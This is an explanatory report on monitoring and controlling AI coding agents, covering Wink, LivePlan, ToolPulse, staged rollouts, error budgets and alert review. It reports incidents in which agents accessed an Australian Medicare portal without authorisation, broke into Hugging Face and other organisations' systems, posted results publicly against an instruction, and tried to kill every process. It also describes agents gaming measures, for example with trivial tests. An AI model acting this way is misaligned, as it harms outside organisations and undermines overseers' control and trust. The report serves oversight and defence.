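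A company can begin with the random sample of changes that its engineers have already judged. In an invented sample of 200 changes, the agent edited a file it had not recently read in 40, and 12 of those (30%) were wrong. Of the other 160, 24 (15%) were wrong. The difference suggests a useful signal, though one that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. With 400 changes and the same percentages, that figure would be below 1%. The company should compare changes of similar type and difficulty, since agents may both read less and fail more on certain kinds of work.

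This would show that the measure predicts faults in individual changes, before anyone has labelled them. It wouldn't show that a falling average warns of a general decline. For that, a company needs a trial planned in advance:

1. Fix the definition of the measure, the alarm threshold and the types of task before collecting any data. If the measure is a list of phrases, freeze the list.
2. Keep the version record for every run, and report the measure separately for each type of task.
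3. Each week, have engineers judge a random sample of changes without seeing the behavioural data. Date each fault from when the agent wrote it, not from when somebody noticed it.
4. Test whether the measure in one week predicts the share of wrong changes in the next, after allowing for the mix of tasks and for everything the company already knew about accuracy at the time.
5. Count the alarms that no decline followed and the declines that no alarm preceded, as well as the successes.

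One company may see only one or two real declines in a year, too few to estimate how reliable the warnings are, but several companies could pool their results. A company can also create declines on purpose, by assigning some runs at random to a lower reasoning effort and checking whether reads per edit and accuracy fall together. The test also needs runs with changes that alter the agent's habits without harming its work, such as a different planning tool. If reads per edit fall just as far in these harmless runs, the measure detects change in general, and an alarm is weak evidence that the patches are getting worse.

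## Can a failing run or a bad release be stopped in time?

A warning helps only if a person or a program acts on it before the harm occurs. The time available varies widely. An agent's run may last four minutes, while a new version of the harness may take weeks to reach every engineer. When an agent enters someone else's system without permission, months can pass before anyone notices.

### Meta's Wink: advice during a run

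Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system at Meta that checks coding agents' trajectories while they work and inserts advice when something looks wrong. The researchers studied hundreds of runs that developers had marked with a "Dislike" and sorted the problems into three categories:

- *Specification drift*: the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested.
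- *Reasoning problems*: the agent gets stuck in a loop, for example by making the same tool call three times in a row.
- *Tool call failures*: the agent keeps calling tools with wrong arguments or ignores their error messages.

A language model checks the trajectory so far for each type of problem. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% precision because a false flag leads to misplaced advice, but this requirement doesn't limit how many problems the model misses.

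The classifiers flagged at least one problem in 29.2% of about 42,900 trajectories, sampled at random from five weeks of real use. If 80% of the flagged trajectories had a genuine problem, they would make up about 23% of the sample, plus any the classifiers missed.

| Problem | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
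| Unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Tool call failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Opus 4.5 ignored fewer instructions than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often. The difference in tool call failures could easily be due to chance. Developers may also have given the two models different work.

Every few steps, Wink sends the agent's trajectory to the classifier in the background while the agent carries on. If the classifier finds a problem, the harness adds advice to the conversation as a system reminder, which the developer doesn't see. In one run, a developer had asked for a particular review tool, but the agent started to read the code itself. After the reminder, it called the tool.

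The drawback is that advice can arrive late, for instance after an operations agent has already restarted a database.

Meta tested Wink for 15 days by switching it on for half of its live traffic. The failure rate for tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, a relative reduction of 4.2%. Token use per session fell by 5.3%, and developers stepped in 4.2% less often. Sessions were also 4.3% shorter, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.073). These improvements are small, and none of these metrics measures whether the agents' code was correct.

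### Would the agents have recovered anyway?

Of the 5,194 runs in which Wink intervened once, a language-model judge classed 4,723 (91%) as recovered. The judge read each run up to Wink's advice and for 15 steps afterwards, checking whether the problem had ended and the run had made clear progress. The researchers checked "tens" of its verdicts and measured its precision at 85.71%. At that precision, 78% of the runs would be correctly classed as recovered, but the judge may also have missed some real recoveries because it counted doubtful cases as failures.

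The figure is also higher because it covers only runs in which Wink intervened once. Runs in which the first advice failed were more likely to need a second intervention, which put them in the other group. The recovery rate was 79% among the 5,360 runs with several interventions and 85% across both groups.

Nanda and colleagues don't report how often runs recovered without advice, so their recovery rate can't show how much the advice helped. The closest evidence comes from a separate test in which Wink checked two sets of runs but advised the agents in only one. It found problems in 18.6% of checks without advice and 15.1% with it, a reduction of less than a fifth. Advice can't prevent the first problem in a run, so these figures can't be converted into recovery rates, but they suggest a much smaller effect than "91% recovered" might imply. Some agents also recovered before late advice reached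 them.

A pilot study in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) found a few similar cases. With one model, agents that received no reminders made the same tool call twice in a row on only three occasions, and each time they did something different at the next step. The researchers therefore designed their system, ToolPulse, to wait for a third identical call.

A reminder can even delay a recovery. In one of the study's tasks, a testing program was missing. The agent without reminders installed it, while the agent with reminders first tried to write code that didn't need it and installed it only after further failures.

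Meta could measure the advice's effect directly by randomly choosing whether to send it each time Wink flags a problem. The same judge could then read the next 15 steps in both groups.

### LivePlan: fixed rules decide when to intervene

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) separates finding problems from correcting them, because a language model that does both may see problems that don't exist. In the paper's system, LivePlan, fixed rules decide whether a run is in trouble, and a language model only writes the advice.

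Some rules block an action before it happens. For example, LivePlan blocks an agent from editing code before it has looked for the bug, or from submitting a patch it hasn't tested. It can block an agent up to five times in a row. Other rules let the action go ahead but add advice, for example when an agent has spent seven consecutive steps reading files. None of the blocking rules would have stopped the subscription patch, because that agent searched, edited and tested in the right order.

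The table shows success rates on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Advice at fixed intervals stands in for systems like Wink, which has no public code.

| Agent's model | No advice | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

Part of the improvement is probably noise. When the researchers ran the agents twice without advice, between 12% and 20% of tasks gave different results. On the remaining tasks, LivePlan's gains shrank by more than a third, to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4 percentage points. Even this comparison needs a third run without advice, because an agent that failed a task twice might pass it on a third attempt. The advice also came from stronger models than those the agents used, so a company that already uses the best available model may gain less.

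Interventions can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. With LivePlan, the three agents failed 2, 2 and 7 tasks that they had solved without advice, compared with 16, 11 and 17 when they received advice every five steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the agents with LivePlan failed 12, 7 and 7 tasks that they had solved without it, but solved 56, 68 and 28 that they had failed. Chance also accounts for some of these new failures.

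In one run with advice at fixed intervals, the agent had just opened the faulty code when the adviser wrongly told it to keep exploring. Five steps later, the adviser suggested a patch, but the agent had already decided to stop.

LivePlan interrupted an agent at step 14 of its work on a bug in Ansible, a tool for configuring servers. Its advice was to stop reading and start editing, and it correctly listed all five parts of the fix. The agent later undid one of them and submitted an incomplete patch. Without advice, the same agent had read until step 24 and then solved the task. The extra reading was evidently useful in this case, although Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to agents not following good advice.

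Yang and colleagues found less benefit when they tested four kinds of reminder on 90 bug-fixing tasks with three models. Agents succeeded in 101 of 270 attempts without reminders and in 99 to 105 with them, depending on the kind. The reminders often changed what agents did next, but agents that left a loop did not necessarily find the bug. The difference from LivePlan's results may be due to the tasks, the models or the advice. LivePlan's largest gains came with the weaker models.

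### Releasing a new version in stages

Stopping a bad release is easier than stopping a bad run, because the company controls how fast the release spreads. In a *staged rollout*, it might use a new harness version for 5% of runs, then 25%, then 50%, then all of them, halting if it does worse than the old version.

The company should assign runs to versions at random. Both versions then handle the same mix of tasks in the same weeks, which avoids the false decline that can appear when August's tasks are harder than June's. If engineers chose the version themselves, those keen to try the new one might have easier or harder tasks than the others.

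At 1,000 changes a month, however, the early stages can reveal only severe faults. The table uses the same error rates as the earlier calculations and assumes that the company can label every change:

| Share of runs on the new version | Changes in a month | Smallest fall from 80% that a month reliably reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 points |
| 25% | 250 | 9 points |
| 50% | 500 | 7.5 points |

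The first stage, in which 5% of runs use the new version, mainly limits the damage. If the new version's accuracy is only 60%, it adds two or three wrong changes a week at this stage, compared with 50 if every run used it.

The company can run its fixed task set before the first stage to catch smaller declines. Large changes in behaviour, such as a steep fall in reads per edit, also take fewer runs to detect than changes in accuracy. Each stage has to last long enough for problems to surface. A rollout that goes from 5% to 100% in three days ends before most reverts and repairs happen, which is one reason for waiting periods like those Anthropic promised after its Claude Code problems.

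### Pinned versions and rollback

A company can run a staged rollout only if it decides when versions change. It can keep that decision by *pinning*, which means specifying an exact model version and harness version instead of accepting the newest ones. It should also set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, so that a vendor's new default doesn't change them.

Pinning a model version doesn't prevent faults on the vendor's servers or stop the vendor from retiring old models. It also delays fixes, so a pinned version needs a scheduled review.

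*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. The company has to keep the old system prompt, settings and tool versions, and check that they still work together. Engineers should practise rolling back before they need to, because the old harness may not work with a tool that has changed since.

Rolling back an agent doesn't remove the code it has already delivered. If a faulty version ran for a week across the whole company, about 250 of its changes might be in the codebase. Engineers can use the version record to list these changes and recheck them, starting with those that affect billing, access rights and customer data. Some actions can't be reversed, such as deleting a record that has no backup or emailing a customer.

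### Error budgets

An *error budget* is an agreed allowance of failures that triggers a halt when it runs out. The idea comes from running web services. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Engineers can keep releasing new features until they use up that allowance, and then they stop and work on reliability.

The subscription company could allow 20 reverts or repairs for every 1,000 agent changes. If the count reached 20, it would freeze new harness versions and require a specialist's approval for risky changes until someone found the cause. The company should agree on this rule in advance, because a halt is much harder to argue for near a deadline.

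By chance alone, an agent that normally causes 15 reverts or repairs per 1,000 changes would reach 20 in about one month in eight. Reverts and repairs also arrive late, so an error budget is slow to reveal a problem. Some failures should count more than others. If an agent deletes customer data without permission even once, that should cause a halt, no matter how much of the budget is left.

### Working out an alert threshold from costs

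A company that monitors its agents every day has to choose how much evidence should trigger an alarm. The cumulative-sum chart described earlier tracks failures on 100 fixed tasks and has three possible thresholds. Suppose that:

- investigating a false alarm costs $4,000 in engineers' time and delayed releases
- a three-point fall in accuracy causes about one extra wrong change a day, which costs $1,500 to find and repair
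- two such declines occur each year

```
yearly cost = false alarms per year × $4,000
            + 2 declines × days of delay × $1,500
```

| Threshold | False alarms per year | Days of delay | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 4 | $24,000 | $12,000 | $36,000 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 7 | $1,800 | $21,000 | $22,800 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 11 | $160 | $33,000 | $33,160 |

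The middle threshold is cheapest. If the agents worked mainly on billing and each day of undetected decline cost more than $3,700, the lowest threshold would be cheaper, even with a false alarm every two months. A real company can only roughly estimate these costs, but writing them down shows which estimate the decision depends on.

The chart eventually detects any lasting decline of this size, so missing one means detecting it late. But a decline that doesn't affect results on the fixed tasks could go undetected for months at any threshold, and the table doesn't include its cost.

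### How long did incidents in 2026 go unnoticed?

The date an incident becomes public is a poor guide to when it happened or when anyone noticed it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI described the work as an internal evaluation.

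Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of the timeline from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accesses the portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 55 at most |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 84 |
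| The agency's security team finds the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 89 |
| The prime minister announces the incident | 23 September | 97 |

Preventing an incident, detecting it and disclosing it require different measures. Better monitoring could have shortened the first 55 days. A faster procedure for notifying others would have helped during the next 29 days, between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Tom's Hardware reports that the agency checked the mailbox, which attracted hoaxes, only once a day.

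Information Age reports that OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI could do this review only because the records of those runs still existed.

The victim may also notice an attack before the developer does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July, at least three months after the earliest breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during tests that began in April.

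All three cases involved agents being tested, often with fewer safeguards than public products, so they don't show how often a company's ordinary coding agents do such things. They also don't show how long detection typically takes, because undiscovered incidents are missing from the record.

### Restoring an agent after a pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused an internal agent and later restored it. The model could work on a problem for very long periods, and during limited internal use it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case, the user told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it also opened a pull request containing them in a public GitHub repository for a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon closed the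 pull request, but this couldn't make the results private again because other contestants had already seen them. Six later record entries cite the pull request.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to a forbidden result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

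OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low-severity, but it gives no counts. The model also didn't always attempt the same action again.

In one of the missed actions, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, because some commands had stopped responding. Its command timed out before it took effect. On a server that customers were using, the same command could have stopped the service.

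OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since. Such a statement needs caution because the Medicare incident had happened a month earlier, possibly with a different model, and OpenAI had not yet recorded it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the Hugging Face incident had added urgency to the company's work on monitoring and containment.

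### Who reviews the alerts?

An agent can receive an unnecessary reminder on every run and carry on, but people who receive mostly false alarms start to ignore them (*alert fatigue*). LivePlan's rules led to advice in 83% to 94% of runs on SWE-bench Pro. If an engineer had been alerted each time, they would have had to check almost every run. A language-model judge marked 700 of ToolPulse's 1,841 alerts for the most common problem as invalid.

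As in triage, monitoring for rare problems produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 1,000 does something dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of such runs but also flags 1% of normal ones. At 1,000 runs a month, it would produce about 11 alerts, ten of them false. That is manageable if someone has time to investigate each one, but at 100,000 runs a month there would be about 1,100 alerts.

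A company can divide the alerts by what they require:

| Alert | Who or what responds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repeats a failed command | The harness | Adds a short reminder to the conversation |
| The agent ignores the reminder, or edits a protected folder | The engineer who started the run | Decides whether to continue, with the run paused |
| The agent acts outside its permissions or on another organisation's system | A security team that is always on call | Stops the run and preserves the records |

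Constellation Research's *OpenAI* describes a similar principle in the company's newer safeguards, where monitoring has several stages and escalates concerns.

The engineer who started a run knows what the agent was supposed to do but also wants it to finish, so a second person should decide on serious alerts. Someone who has approved 20 false alarms in a row may approve the next one without reading it. The company can test its reviewers by planting a few test cases, and can check a random sample of dismissed alerts for mistakes. Every alert needs a named owner and a time limit. Otherwise it may sit unread, as OpenAI's email did for a day and a half.

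Repeated alerts about the same problem add little. One version of ToolPulse, which used a language model to write specific advice, issued 1,124 alerts for the most common problem, and 974 of them came at consecutive steps, in series of up to 30. Agents made a useful correction after 60% of the valid alerts, compared with 70% when they received a brief reminder.

### When a measure becomes a target

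People rewarded for improving a measure may find ways to improve it without doing better work. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A team that has nearly used up its error budget can reclassify a failure as a planned change. If managers set a target for fewer alerts, the easiest way to reach it is to make the monitor less sensitive.

OpenAI has been adjusting its monitor to interrupt users less often. A company that does the same should replay its saved incidents after every adjustment to check that the monitor still catches them.

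The recovery rate also depends on how recovery is defined. When ToolPulse warned agents about repeating an identical call, they stopped after 80 of 164 alerts (49%). In 60 of those 80 cases, the agent repeated a call again later in the task, so only 20 alerts (12%) led to a lasting change. A team that reported only whether the agent stopped could overstate how well the alerts worked.

Agents can also satisfy a measure without doing the work it is meant to track. If the harness blocks every untested patch, an agent may run a trivial test. If engineers adjust the system prompt until reads per edit rise, the agent may open more files without using what they contain.

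A company can pair measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time, such as the number of merged changes and the share that later need repair. It can also set no targets for some measures, and have engineers who don't report to the team check a random sample of the team's changes each month. If the measures improve but the sampled changes don't, the company should trust the sample.
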